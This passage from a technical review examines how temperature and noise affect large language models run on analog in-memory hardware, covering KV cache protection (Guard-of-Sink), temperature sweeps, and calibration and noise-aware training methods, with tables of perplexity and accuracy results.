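The simulations in the previous section mostly add a fixed amount of noise and measure the harm. To predict how a model behaves on a warming chip, researchers also have to decide how much noise goes with each temperature. In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (July 2026), researchers from Beihang University, the University of Hong Kong and two other Chinese universities did this for the KV cache, which most designs keep digital. They simulated models that store the cache on analog arrays, using one noise level they assigned to 25 °C and others for hotter chips, up to 125 °C.

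### Why the cache is exposed

A chip writes a model's weights once, before anyone uses the model, so it can check each cell repeatedly. A correction measured afterward helps with every later request. The chip has less time to write the key-value cache, because each new token adds a key and a value in every block while the model is running. A correction fitted to one cache entry is useless once the chip overwrites that entry.

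The model also rereads each entry for every later token. In a text of 8,000 tokens, it reads the first token's key and value 7,999 more times, so one bad write can affect every later token.

Engineers disagree about whether to store the cache this way. The researchers argue that advances in RRAM and PCM have made repeated writing feasible with reasonable energy use. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, consider such memories too slow, too energy-intensive and too quick to wear out. Dhingra and colleagues estimate that computing attention on resistive cells would take about 50,000 rewrites for one 1,024-token input to BERT-Large, while the cells survive between 1 million and 1 billion writes. At that rate they would wear out after 20 to 20,000 inputs. A cache wears the cells less because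 the chip writes each entry once and then only reads it, but every new conversation still starts a new cache.

### The first and the latest tokens

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models tend to put the surplus weight on the first token, usually a start marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

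Suppose the sink scores 5 and 100 other tokens each score 0. The sink gets 60% of the attention and the others share 40%. If an error lowers the sink's score to 4, its share falls to 35% and the others get 65%, so the block mixes in much more irrelevant material. If an error instead raises one of the other scores from 0 to 1, that token's share rises only from 0.4% to 1.1%. Every later token also attends to the sink, so an error there affects all of them.

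The latest tokens also matter because they carry the immediate context and get a lot of attention. The measured harm to Qwen3-8B was largest at the start of a text, close to zero in the middle, and larger again toward the end. In one example, noise in the cache flattened the attention pattern, reducing its similarity to the noise-free pattern to 0.52, where 1 means identical.

### Nine models at the 25 °C noise level

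The main comparison used texts of 8,000 tokens, 8-bit weights and converters, and a noise level of 0.10, which the researchers assign to 25 °C. The table gives each model's perplexity. The number after each name is its size in billions of weights, and the last column shows the effect of the protection method described below.

| Model | No noise | Cache on analog arrays | Same, with 128 tokens kept digital |
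|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 12.35 | 80.98 | 14.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.42 | 100.78 | 17.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.79 | 38.84 | 13.68 |
| OLMo 7B | 16.11 | 17.33 | 16.32 |
| OLMoE 7B | 7.02 | 9.02 | 7.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.64 | 15.54 | 10.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.26 | 19.00 | 9.53 |
| DeepSeek 16B | 9.05 | 12.50 | 9.72 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.87 | 11.20 | 7.38 |
| Average | 11.06 | 33.91 | 11.95 |

The two smallest models collapse and account for most of the rise in average perplexity. Without them, the average rises from 10.2 to 17.6. Size is not the only factor, since perplexity doubles in Llama 3 8B but rises by only 8% in the slightly smaller OLMo. The paper gives two values for Qwen3-8B with an unprotected cache, 15.54 in its main table and 21.54 in its introduction. The average of 33.91 is consistent with the lower value.

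All this damage occurs at the noise level meant to represent room temperature, so a cache stored on analog arrays would need protection even on a cool chip.

### Keeping a few tokens digital

The Guard-of-Sink method keeps the cache entries of the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory and puts the rest on analog arrays. As the text grows, the oldest of the 120 has to move to the arrays. An array can write many rows at once, so moving one token at a time would waste most of its write capacity. The chip collects departing entries until it has a full batch, writes and checks them, and only then deletes the digital copies. In simulation, batching raised the share of rows in use during writing from 23.1% to 91.2%.

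The scores from the digital and analog parts go into one softmax, so no token drops out of the calculation. The digital copies avoid the errors of writing the cache and reading it back, but they still contain any errors the analog arrays made when computing the keys and values.

The design has two versions. In the first, analog arrays hold the middle of the cache while the model writes its answer. In the second, the arrays help only with the prompt, after which the system keeps a complete digital copy of the cache and writes the answer with digital circuits. Average perplexity was 11.95 for the first version and 11.51 for the second.

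Protecting both ends of the text worked better than protecting either one alone. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 11.48 with only the first tokens protected, 11.72 with only the latest, and 10.67 with both. Protecting 128 tokens chosen at random gave 12.61, better than the 15.54 of the unprotected cache. This suggests that the middle tokens matter too, since a random 128 out of 8,000 would rarely include the first one.

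The method also worked on longer texts. As the text grew from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, perplexity with the unprotected cache rose from 12.08 to 52.63. With the same 128 tokens protected, perplexity at 512,000 tokens was 12.02, which is 0.46 above that of the noise-free model. Most of the harm in long texts therefore seems to come from errors in a few important entries rather than from the growing number of noisy entries in the middle.

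### The temperature sweep

The researchers ran Qwen3-8B at noise levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which they assign to 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 °C. They tested it on questions about everyday physical situations (PIQA), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and math problems (GSM8K and MATH-500).

With an unprotected cache, accuracy changed little at lower temperatures but fell sharply at higher ones, most of all on the two math tests. With either version of Guard-of-Sink, accuracy stayed close to that of the noise-free model at every temperature. The table gives the GSM8K scores at 100 °C, along with the energy and time needed to write the answers, relative to the unprotected cache.

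| Cache design | GSM8K accuracy | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 42.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averaging | 61.4% | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Calibration | 65.1% | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| First 8 and latest 120 tokens digital | 80.2% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Whole cache digital while answering | 84.8% | 1.16 | 1.14 |

The energy figures are estimates for a design that nobody has built. Reading the whole cache digitally uses only 16% more energy than reading it all from analog arrays. Keeping the middle tokens analog uses about 11% less energy than the fully digital version but lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, so a designer might reasonably decide that an analog cache isn't worth the trouble.

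### Why accuracy holds and then drops

When a model picks its highest-scoring token, an error changes the choice only if it is large enough to put another token on top. Suppose the right token scores 6 higher than the next-highest token, and the error in that gap has a standard deviation of 1 at 25 °C that grows by 1 for every 25 degrees, as the researchers' noise levels do. These numbers are illustrative. The table gives the chance that the other token outscores the right one, and the chance that all 20 such choices in an answer are right.

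| Temperature | Lead divided by noise | Chance of a wrong token | 20 decisions all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 6 | about 1 in a billion | almost 100% |
| 50 °C | 3 | 0.13% | 97% |
| 75 °C | 2 | 2.3% | 63% |
| 100 °C | 1.5 | 6.7% | 25% |
| 125 °C | 1.2 | 11.5% | 9% |

From 25 to 50 °C, the chance of a wrong token grows more than a millionfold but is still too small to notice. At 100 °C, it is noticeable everywhere. Judging by the last column, the math tests probably lost the most accuracy because a worked solution depends on many decisions.

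Because real leads vary in size, the accuracy of a whole model should fall more gradually than the table suggests. A token that leads by only 2 would lose 2.3% of the time at 25 °C and 16% at 50 °C. Perplexity rises before accuracy falls because it depends on the probability of the right token, even when that token still wins. If the lead over a single rival shrinks from 2 to 1.5, the model still picks the same token, but that token's probability falls from 88% to 82%. This would explain how noise can raise Qwen3-8B's perplexity by almost half while its test scores barely change.

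### What the noise levels leave out

The researchers fitted their noise model to measurements from hundreds of chips and checked it against other measurements, with a KL divergence of only 0.003. They did not run the language models on those chips at any temperature. The main text gives the noise level for each temperature but not the measurements that link the two.

The pairing itself looks odd. The five levels lie exactly on the line

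σ = T / 250

with the temperature T in degrees Celsius. On this line, noise would vanish at 0 °C, which happens on no real chip. It also makes noise five times as large at 125 °C as at 25 °C, while thermal noise rises by only 16%. Differences between cells could grow faster than that, but in the phase-change cells that Giannopoulos and colleagues simulated, they left an error of about 12% at 100 °C after correction for the average shift. Combined with independent noise of 10%, that gives about 16%, well short of 40%. The comparison is rough, because the cells may differ and noise levels follow different scales in different papers. Still, such round numbers look more like a convenient scale than a fitted curve.

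Some of the same researchers avoid this reading in a later paper. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, simulated image generators with a noise model fitted to 28-nanometer flash chips, and they state that their noise level is not a direct temperature label. Their model has three fitted numbers. Two set the weight error, whose variance is

σ_W² = a × |W| + b

where W is the weight, and the third sets the output noise. They fitted all three separately for each operating condition, using several hundred measured multiplications. Doing the same at each temperature would give a sweep a firmer basis. It would also show whether the extra error sits in the weights, where it repeats, or in the output, where it changes with every read.

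Even a well-fitted noise level describes only random errors that average to zero. On the BrainScaleS-2 chip, Summ and colleagues found that a falling gain and separate shifts in each neuron caused most of the damage, while random noise shrank. If heat lowers the gain of every cached key by 10%, the sink's score in the earlier example falls from 5 to 4.5, and its share of attention falls from 60% to 47%. If each of the 128 numbers in the key is instead wrong by an independent 10%, and their products with the query are similar in size and sign, the score moves by only about 0.04 and the share by about one point. A simulation with independent errors would therefore miss most of the lost attention. However, a single scale factor can correct a loss of gain shared by all the keys, so a chip with good correction might do better than the sweep predicts.

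Heat should also affect the cache differently from the fixed weights. A chip may write its weights at 25 °C and read them at 100 °C, so the reads include the full shift in conductance. But it writes a cache entry when it is already warm and reads it soon afterward. If the chip checks the entry as it writes, it corrects much of the shift in the cell. Treating heat as extra noise may therefore be a better approximation for the cache than for the weights.

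Heat would affect the weights too, and the temperature sweep probably understates that effect. In the flash-chip tests described in the previous section, Llama-3 8B lost 23.6 points on GSM8K when its fixed weight matrices had an effective noise level of 0.15. Qwen3-8B with Guard-of-Sink scored 84.8% at a level of 0.40, even though Guard-of-Sink does not protect the weight matrices from errors. Either the two noise scales differ greatly, or the researchers raised the noise mainly in the cache. In the second case, the 100 °C scores reflect a cache at that temperature but weights that are much cooler.

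Some effects of heat depend on a token's age, so a single noise level can't represent them. Leroux and colleagues store the cache in gain cells, which hold a charge on a small capacitor and use a transistor to turn its voltage into a current. Gain cells can be written quickly and many times, but the charge leaks away with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Their simulated GPT-2 keeps the latest 1,024 tokens and takes 0.78 microseconds per token for attention, so the oldest entry loses about 15% of its signal. After retraining for this hardware, the model averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the original model.

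Transistors leak more as they heat up. In the transistor that Talukder and colleagues measured, leakage rose by a factor of about 50 between 27 and 127 °C. If the gain cells leaked 50 times faster, an entry 100 tokens old would keep less than half its signal and the oldest would keep almost none. The model would gradually lose the earlier part of the text, while recent tokens stayed fairly accurate. Cells with oxide transistors can hold their charge about 1,000 times longer, which would offset this faster leakage. A complete model would also take longer per token, giving the charge more time to leak.

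### Other simulated sweeps

*ROMER* also tests a language model across a range of temperatures. The model is the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B, and the noise affects its stored weights. The paper has the same two lead authors as the KV cache paper, so the two are not independent.

| Condition | Perplexity of Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|
| No noise | 10.83 |
| 25 °C | 11.61 |
| 45 °C | 12.75 |
| 65 °C | 15.57 |
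| 85 °C | 24.87 |

The harm, measured by the logarithm of perplexity, slightly more than doubles with every 20-degree rise in temperature. It increases smoothly, as expected for perplexity from the margin argument.

Test scores in the same paper fell between the two temperatures tested rather than staying flat. DeepSeek-MoE-16B, another mixture-of-experts model, had already lost accuracy at 25 °C and lost almost as much again by 80 °C.

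| Test | No noise | 25 °C | 80 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 79.8% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 72.5% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.1% | 41.5% | 36.8% |

Accuracy holds over the first part of a temperature sweep only if the model's leads are large compared with the noise. In this test, many of DeepSeek's leads were evidently small enough for the noise at 25 °C to reverse.

The temperature labels in this paper are also imprecise. The smaller model, OLMoE, had a perplexity of 13.13 at 80 °C in one test and 35.3 at 85 °C in another. A 5 °C difference can't plausibly explain that gap, so the two tests probably used different texts or noise settings. Like the KV cache sweep, this sweep models heat as stronger independent noise in each weight.

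Earlier work on other networks makes the same assumption. Sharma and colleagues used it for image classifiers, and Dhingra and colleagues used it for BERT-type models on two sentence-classification tasks. Dhingra and colleagues use rounding to explain why they saw no loss at 57 °C. Each cell has four levels, and they reason that errors too small to cross the boundary between levels do no harm. This would also keep accuracy flat before it drops, but it doesn't match how an array works. The ADC rounds only the sum of a column's currents, so small errors in single cells still reach the sum.

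### No measurement on a hot chip

No published study appears to have measured a language model's accuracy on analog hardware at several temperatures. Researchers have tested much smaller networks this way, such as the spoken-word classifier on BrainScaleS-2. The flash-chip tests of Llama-3 8B give one effective noise level, not a series of temperatures.

*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports the closest measurement of a complete transformer. A single chip stored ALBERT's 7.1 million analog weights in 28.3 million phase-change cells, and all 12 layers used the same weights. Accuracy averaged 1.8% below the digital version over seven language-understanding tasks, with no loss on several of them. Fine-tuning the weights for the hardware had raised accuracy by an average of 4.4%.

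Over 30 days, drift lowered accuracy by roughly 5%, and recalibration cut that loss to less than 1%. These results show the effect of time, not temperature. ALBERT also has no growing cache and doesn't write long answers, where an early mistake could affect the rest.

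## Corrections and training methods, and whether they hold when the temperature changes

Heat shifts the output of a whole array, changes some weights more than others, and widens the differences between cells. No single method corrects all three effects. A scale factor removes a shift that every cell shares, but random differences between cells require extra copies of the weights or a model that tolerates those differences better. Most methods designed for language models make the model more tolerant, and researchers have mostly tested them at one fixed temperature.

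### One scale factor for an array

If heat multiplies every conductance in an array by the same factor, h, the current in each column is also multiplied by h, because it is a sum of conductances times voltages. If the chip can determine h, its digital logic can restore the right answer by dividing every output by h.

It can measure h with a reference column, an extra column of cells with known conductances. If that column passed 100 µA just after writing and passes 112 µA now at the same voltage, h is 1.12. Global drift compensation, described earlier, works the same way but uses the ordinary columns. The measurement captures the combined effect of heat and aging. A 1% error in reading the reference column becomes a 1% error in every output.

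The chip can instead measure its temperature and look up h in a stored table. Giannopoulos and colleagues prefer this method because it adds no measurement between the input and the corrected output. The table is based on earlier measurements of how the cells respond to heat, so it becomes less accurate as the array ages and drift changes that response.

Either way, the chip has to update the factor as its temperature changes. At 60 °C, the conductance of amorphous material with an activation energy of 0.20 eV rises by about 2% per degree. The carbon liner described earlier changes by about 1% per degree, and a metal nitride liner by about 0.3%. To keep the scale within 1%, the chip would need a new factor every half degree for the amorphous material, every degree for carbon and every three degrees for the nitride.

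### The formula for projected cells

Projected phase-change cells suit a stored function because the liner carries most of the current and has the same composition in every cell. Giannopoulos and colleagues describe the liner's conductance as

G(T) = G0 / (1 + a(T − T0))

where G0 is the conductance at a reference temperature T0, and a is the liner's temperature coefficient. G0 differs from cell to cell because it represents the weight, but a does not. The current in a column at temperature T is therefore

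I(T) = V_1 × G_1(T) + V_2 × G_2(T) + … = I(T0) / (1 + a(T − T0))

The factor for the whole array is

h(T) = 1 / (1 + a(T − T0))

In the simulation, a is −0.003 per degree and T0 is 30 °C. At 55 °C, h = 1/(1 − 0.075) = 1.081, so every output is about 8% too high until the logic divides it by 1.081.

This first-order formula ignores the small current through the amorphous material. A second-order formula adds it, using the average activation energy Ea:

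h(T) = [λ / (1 + a(T − T0)) + exp((Ea/k)(1/T0 − 1/T))] / (1 + λ)

Here λ is the ratio of the liner's conductance to that of the amorphous material at T0, and the temperatures in the exponential are in kelvin. With λ = 500 and Ea = 0.20 eV, the second formula gives 1.083 at 55 °C and 1.272 at 100 °C. The simpler first formula gives 1.081 and 1.266, so it is off by about 0.1% and 0.5%.

In a simulated array of 256 × 256 cells, the first-order formula reduced the error by a factor of 20 to 30, and the second-order formula reduced it by a further factor of 10 to 15. In the test on real cells between 25 and 55 °C described earlier, the first-order formula gave a precision comparable to 8-bit digital arithmetic. Its errors were biased to one side, as expected, because it leaves out the amorphous current. The second-order formula centered the errors but improved the precision only slightly, because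 read noise and other flaws in the cells hid most of the gain.

The test measured each cell separately and added the currents in high precision, so it left out errors from wires and shared converters. It also stopped at 55 °C, well below the temperatures that some stacked chips reach in simulation.

### Does one factor work for a language model?

The best evidence that scaling can work without a liner comes from the IBM experiments on 10,000 doped GST cells described earlier, in which one scale factor per array prevented any significant loss of accuracy. The researchers built a model that reproduces how the cells respond to temperature and drift. They then ran a simple layered network, a convolutional network of the kind used for images, and a recurrent network, which processes sequences. Together, the three networks had more than 1.1 million phase-change weights.

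The physics should carry over to language models, because an array performs the same multiplication for any model. It is less clear whether a language model would tolerate the errors that remain after scaling. Small weights in phase-change memory rise with temperature by larger factors than big ones, and activation energies differ between cells, so the scaled weights are still wrong. Unlike a classifier, a language model takes its own output as input, so a mistake can affect the text that follows. An 8-billion-weight model also has about 7,000 times as many weights as these networks.

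Results at a constant temperature suggest that language models have less room for error. Büchel and colleagues simulated two small language models with the programming noise of IBM's 64-core chip, without the effects of heat. Average accuracy fell by 8.0 points in Phi-3-mini and 9.8 points in Llama-3.2-1B, and accuracy on GSM8K, a school math test, fell by 21 and 23 points. A scale factor can't remove these errors, and the spread that heat adds between cells would add to them. The IBM result therefore shows that scaling corrects the shared part of the shift, but it doesn't show that a language model would keep its accuracy on a hot chip.

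### Correcting the shift inside the circuit

Designers can also cancel a conductance shift that cells share before it reaches the digital logic. The chip in *An embedded PCM Peripheral Unit adding Analog MAC In-Memory Computing Feature* computes with the ratio of two conductances, so if a weight cell and a reference cell both lose 20% of their conductance, the ratio stays the same. As with a reference column, the result depends on how closely the two cells change together. Baking the chip at 85 °C for a day tested how well the ratio holds under drift and other lasting changes, more than under the immediate shift in a warm cell.

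Researchers at Aalto University built TRIM, a circuit that changes the voltage across the cells as the chip warms to cancel the change in their resistance. A reference voltage that falls steadily with temperature supplies the correction, so the circuit needs no lookup table or external parts. The researchers measured one column, made in a 65-nanometer process, from −20 to 60 °C. The correction improved the accuracy of the column's arithmetic by 91.3% and restored all the accuracy the test network had lost. TRIM corrects first-order effects, which change almost linearly with temperature. The conductance of amorphous phase-change material rises exponentially, which is not close to linear over a wide temperature range.

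Zurla and colleagues' 28-nanometer chip covers the widest temperature range, with a multiplication error below 2.14% from −40 to 125 °C. Its 4 million phase-change cells store eight layers of 512 × 512 weights, using two cells per weight. Of the chips with dense, non-volatile memory discussed here, it comes closest to what a language model would need, although storing a billion weights would take almost 480 of these units.

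The effect of a 2.14% error on a language model depends on what the percentage is measured against. The error would be small compared with the noise in the earlier simulations if it is 2.14% of a typical output. If it is 2.14% of the largest possible output, it would be larger than many of the outputs, because most sums fill only a small part of the range.

### Shifts that depend on the weight or the location

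A lookup table can hold a separate correction for each weight value. Singh, Numan and colleagues (2024), in *On-chip Built-In Self-Calibration of Thermal Variations*, built a test chip that stores 7-bit weights in SRAM and multiplies with small networks of resistors. A sensor on the chip tracks the temperature. When it changes by at least 7.5 °C, the chip looks up how far each weight value has shifted and rewrites the stored weight to compensate:

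new weight = old weight − shift at this temperature

For example, a weight that should read as 50 but would read as 52 is changed to 48. This approach can correct errors that a single scale factor cannot, such as when small weights grow by larger factors than big ones.

Singh and colleagues measured one multiplying cell from −20 to 60 °C and used the results to simulate a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Before correction, the outputs were about 5 steps of the 7-bit scale too low on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 steps. Correction reduced the average error to 0.1 steps and the standard deviation to 1.0.

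| Temperature | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| −20 °C | 36% | 85% |
| 27 °C | 85% | 85% |
| 60 °C | 27% | 89% |

The simulation applies measurements of one cell to the whole array, so it leaves out differences between cells. The method also relies on SRAM, which the chip can rewrite quickly and without wear. Rewriting phase-change or resistive cells whenever a chip warms by a few degrees would wear them out and leave a new programming error each time.

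Some designs for resistive memory react to hot spots. *HR3AM*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, lowers the number of bits per weight when part of the chip gets too hot, and pairs up tiles to even out the effects of heat. According to a comparison by Singh and colleagues, this raised accuracy on handwritten digits at 60 °C from 55% to 92%. WRAP, a framework by Chen, Gu and colleagues, takes heat into account when assigning a network's weights to the parts of an array.

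Sharma and colleagues object to moving weights away from hot areas for two reasons. Moving weights means rewriting the cells more often, which shortens their life. Methods that only lower the peak temperature also leave the network as sensitive to heat as before, so accuracy falls along the same curve but not as far.

### Extra copies

When cells differ at random, storing a weight several times and averaging the results reduces the error, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues described earlier. With n copies whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error falls by a factor of √n.

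Copies also reduce the error that remains after the chip corrects for the average shift caused by heat. In the phase-change example with activation energies that vary by 0.015 eV, each cell's typical remaining error at 100 °C is 12%. With four copies, it falls to 6%, about what a single copy has at 60 °C.

Averaging does nothing for a shift that all the copies share. If the shared error is s and each copy has an independent error of r, the total is

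√(s² + r²/n)

With s and r both at 10%, the error is 14.1% with one copy and 11.2% with four, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 10%. The extra copies are worth using only if the chip scales its outputs first.

### Training with random noise

Training with random noise teaches a network to tolerate errors in its weights. In 2020, Joshi and colleagues used an early version of this method to prepare image classifiers for phase-change memory. The software adds new random errors to the weights at each training step and uses the noisy result to update the clean weights, so the network can't learn to cancel any particular set of errors.

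A short calculation shows what this training protects against. Let L be the network's loss, w_i its weights and δ_i the error in each weight. For small errors near the end of training, where the slope of the loss is close to zero,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ × (sum over all i and j of H_ij × δ_i × δ_j)

H_ij describes how steeply the loss curves when weights i and j change together. If the errors are independent, average to zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the products of different errors also average to zero. Only the terms with i = j remain, and the average increase in loss is

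½ × σ² × (H_11 + H_22 + … + H_nn)

Training with noise reduces this sum. If heat multiplies all the weights by 1 + c, each error is c × w_i. The products of different errors no longer average to zero, and the increase in loss is

½ × c² × (sum over all i and j of H_ij × w_i × w_j)

This sum has n² terms, but noisy training acts directly on only n of the curvatures, so a network trained with random noise may still be vulnerable to a shared shift. This is consistent with the simulated transformers described earlier, which learned to tolerate Gaussian noise but still failed when the wires lost too much voltage.

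### Analog Foundation Models

Büchel and colleagues applied noisy training to complete language models, starting with Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model first generated 20 billion tokens of text, so the researchers did not need its original training data. A copy of the model then learned to reproduce the original's predictions while software simulated analog hardware.

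The simulation rounded the inputs and outputs of each matrix to 8 bits, with ranges that stay fixed while the model runs. It added Gaussian noise to each weight with a standard deviation of 2–3% of the largest weight in the same column. It also clipped the largest weights after every training step.

Clipping improved the models' robustness more than the added noise did, and the two together worked best. Clipping helps because arrays scale weights relative to the largest one, so one very large weight pushes all the others into the low conductances, where phase-change cells have the largest errors relative to the values they store. In the formula fitted to IBM's 64-core chip, the typical error is 55% for a weight that is 0.04 of the largest. If clipping cuts the largest weight to a fifth of its size, the same weight rises to 0.2 of the maximum and its error falls to 19%.

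The researchers then tested the models with noise based on that chip, using ten random sets of errors. The table compares them with digital models that use 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs and were trained for rounding with a standard method. The averages cover nine tests.

| Model | Phi-3-mini, average | Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, digital | 70.0% | 79.9% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
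| Original, analog noise | 62.0% | 58.5% | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| Trained for analog, analog noise | 66.2% | 71.4% | 40.9% | 30.8% |
| 4-bit, digital | 65.7% | 69.9% | 40.2% | 27.0% |
| 4-bit, analog noise | 60.6% | 60.1% | 37.9% | 20.9% |

The analog versions were about as accurate as the 4-bit digital ones, which many users accept, but much less accurate than the original models, especially in math. Training for digital rounding gave less protection, because rounding errors are the same every time and the model can adapt to them.

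Noise also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82.0% of harmful prompts in a safety test without noise, but only 73.3% with analog noise. The version trained for analog hardware refused 80.7% with noise. The small Llama model didn't show this drop, and its results varied a lot between sets of errors.

Büchel and colleagues list temperature-dependent changes in conductance among the problems of analog hardware, but their tests vary the kind and size of the noise, not the temperature. They doubled the programming noise, tried a noise model from resistive memory, and added read noise and drift. Their models beat the 4-bit models in every test, by up to 20.6 points with doubled noise. These results are encouraging for a warm chip whose cells differ more from one another, but they provide little evidence about a shift that all the cells share.

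Clipping might help with heat as well. In the simple phase-change model from the section on stored weights, a weight that is 0.2 of the maximum grows 2.7-fold between 25 and 100 °C, while one that is 0.5 grows only 1.7-fold. Clipping moves small weights up the scale, so it should reduce the distortion, but only measurements on hot cells could confirm this.

### Rescaling and rotating a model without training

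Other methods change how the arrays represent a model without changing the function it computes. The simplest is rescaling. If one input is usually around 100 and the rest are around 1, the DAC needs a wide range and rounds the small inputs badly. Dividing the large input by 10 and multiplying the matching weights by 10 gives the same product with a narrower input range.

NORA applies this idea to language models on analog hardware. Karfakis and Gupta, who compared it with their own method, note that it needs separate settings for each column and a DAC that adjusts its range for each input, and that it doesn't address drift. Rescaling also moves some of the error into the weights, because the enlarged weights set the scale for all the others and increase their errors. This seems poorly suited to a warm phase-change or resistive chip, where heat already changes the stored weights.

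Karfakis and Gupta's method spreads out large values instead of moving them. It rewrites a layer's multiplication, Wx, as

Wx = R_outᵀ × (R_out × W × R_inᵀ) × (R_in × (x − μ)) + Wμ

Here μ is the average input, measured in advance, and R_out and R_in are rotations, which change the numbers in a vector without changing its length. The chip stores the rotated weights in its arrays. Digital logic subtracts μ from the input and rotates the result. After the arrays multiply, it reverses the output rotation and adds Wμ, which never passes through the noisy arrays.

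The rotations are Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. A four-number rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into four numbers of size 4, which halves the largest value but keeps the sum of squares at 64. The ADC can then use a narrower range with finer steps, and a given error in conductance causes a smaller error in the weights. In Qwen3-1.7B, the two rotations together cut the ratio of the largest weight to the typical one by a factor of 2.9.

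An ordinary Hadamard rotation can also concentrate an error shared by all columns, such as noise in a reference column, in a single output. Karfakis and Gupta avoid this by using a special form that keeps shared errors spread out. They also rotate the inputs separately within each tile, because mixing inputs across tiles would make more partial sums large.

They simulated phase-change and resistive arrays of 512 × 512 cells, reading the weights one day after writing them. On resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, scored 27.0% without their method and 72.2% with it, compared with 74.4% when run digitally. With 6-bit and 8-bit ADCs, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 came within 4 points of their digital scores, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B were further behind. They also tested their method under the conditions used by Büchel and colleagues.

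| Model with analog noise | Unmodified | Trained for analog | Rotated, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

These scores average four multiple-choice tests, which do not require long answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell far more on math problems than on other tests, so the scores may make all three versions look better than they are.

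The method assumes programming noise, read noise and drift, and the tests vary the age of the weights up to five days but not the temperature. Drift weakens the currents of phase-change cells, but heat strengthens them. Heat could therefore push currents above the ADC ranges, which the method sets in advance for the currents expected after a given amount of drift, and the ADC would clip them. The chip measures one drift factor when it reads the weights, and this factor would correct much of a rise in current shared across cells, but it can't recover values that the ADC has already clipped.

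### Training for several temperatures

The most direct approach is to train a network for the temperatures at which the chip will run. Meng, Shim and colleagues did this for image classifiers on resistive memory in *Temperature-Resilient RRAM-Based In-Memory Computing for DNN Inference*, using cells measured at up to 120 °C. In the first stage of training, the network learns to tolerate the errors at 25 and 35 °C, with the earlier version of the network teaching the later one. In the second, the weights stay fixed while the network learns separate normalization settings for 55, 85 and 120 °C. The chip can switch between these settings without rewriting any cells.

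Sharma and colleagues tested this kind of training on a simulated resistive-memory chip. A network did well near the temperatures it had trained on but worse in between. When they trained all the weights at five noise levels in rising order, the network adapted to the last level and lost what it had learned at the first ones. At low temperatures, it became less accurate than a network trained without noise. Networks running on real hardware, the BrainScaleS-2 chip, similarly lost accuracy away from their calibration temperature.

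In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, training at more temperatures helped, but the result depended on the order of the temperatures. A more basic limit is that the trained weights are still written to the same cells that heat will change.

### Keeping sensitive parameters on stable memory

ThRIve, the method that Sharma and colleagues propose, puts the part of the network that learned to handle heat on memory that heat hardly affects. The original weights stay on resistive, phase-change or ferroelectric cells. Next to each weight matrix W, the designers add two narrow matrices, A and B, and store them in SRAM. The layer then computes

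output = W_noisy × x + B × A × x

A and B form a low-rank adapter, which engineers often use to fine-tune language models. ThRIve adds noise to W and trains only the adapter. The adapter changes the layer's output in ways that make the network less likely to fail. It can't cancel the errors in W one by one, because they are random and the adapter has far fewer numbers than W.

The training alternates between finding the noise level at which the network currently does worst and training the adapter at that level. This removes the need to choose a list of temperatures and their order in advance.

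The researchers simulated three image classifiers at 50 temperatures between 300 and 400 K (27 to 127 °C). Average accuracy stayed within 2% of the noise-free score and varied by less than 2% over the whole range. One network's accuracy stayed within the same limits when parts of the chip were at different temperatures.

These results may not carry over to language models. Sharma and colleagues tested ThRIve only on image networks and simulated heat as random noise that averages to zero. Their tests on combined hardware also updated each network's stored normalization averages with every batch of images, which large language models generally can't do. These updates can correct changes in the average and spread of each layer's outputs, so they may account for part of the result.

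Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, kept the weights of MobileBERT, a compact transformer for text, on simulated phase-change arrays and ran adapters for language tasks on digital processors. With weight noise at a relative amplitude of 6.7% during training, the adapters worked about as well as retraining the whole model. After ten simulated years of drift, the adapted model scored 85.4 on a reading test, and the fully retrained model scored 85.1.

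They also trained adapters for LLaMA 3.1 8B. When they tried to teach the model math by rewarding correct answers, noise of 6.7% made its first attempts almost random, so there was little to reward. Reducing the noise to 3.0% made training easier but gave the model less training at the higher noise level. They tested the effect of time since the arrays were written, but not of temperature. As a chip ages or warms, its owner can train new adapters and load them without rewriting the arrays.

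Guard-of-Sink, described earlier, applies the same principle to the KV cache by keeping the most important cached tokens in digital memory.

### What each method costs

Some methods need a lot of training before the chip runs, and others add circuits or digital computation to every multiplication.

| Method | Preparation | Cost while running | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored function (Giannopoulos and colleagues) | Measure the material once | Temperature sensor, and a correction to each output | Real cells, 25 to 55 °C |
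| TRIM | No training | 2% more area, less than 0.02% more power | One real column, −20 to 60 °C |
| Rewriting SRAM weights (Singh and colleagues) | Measure the shift at each temperature | 0.9–3% more area, and up to 30% more time for writing weights | One real cell, −20 to 60 °C |
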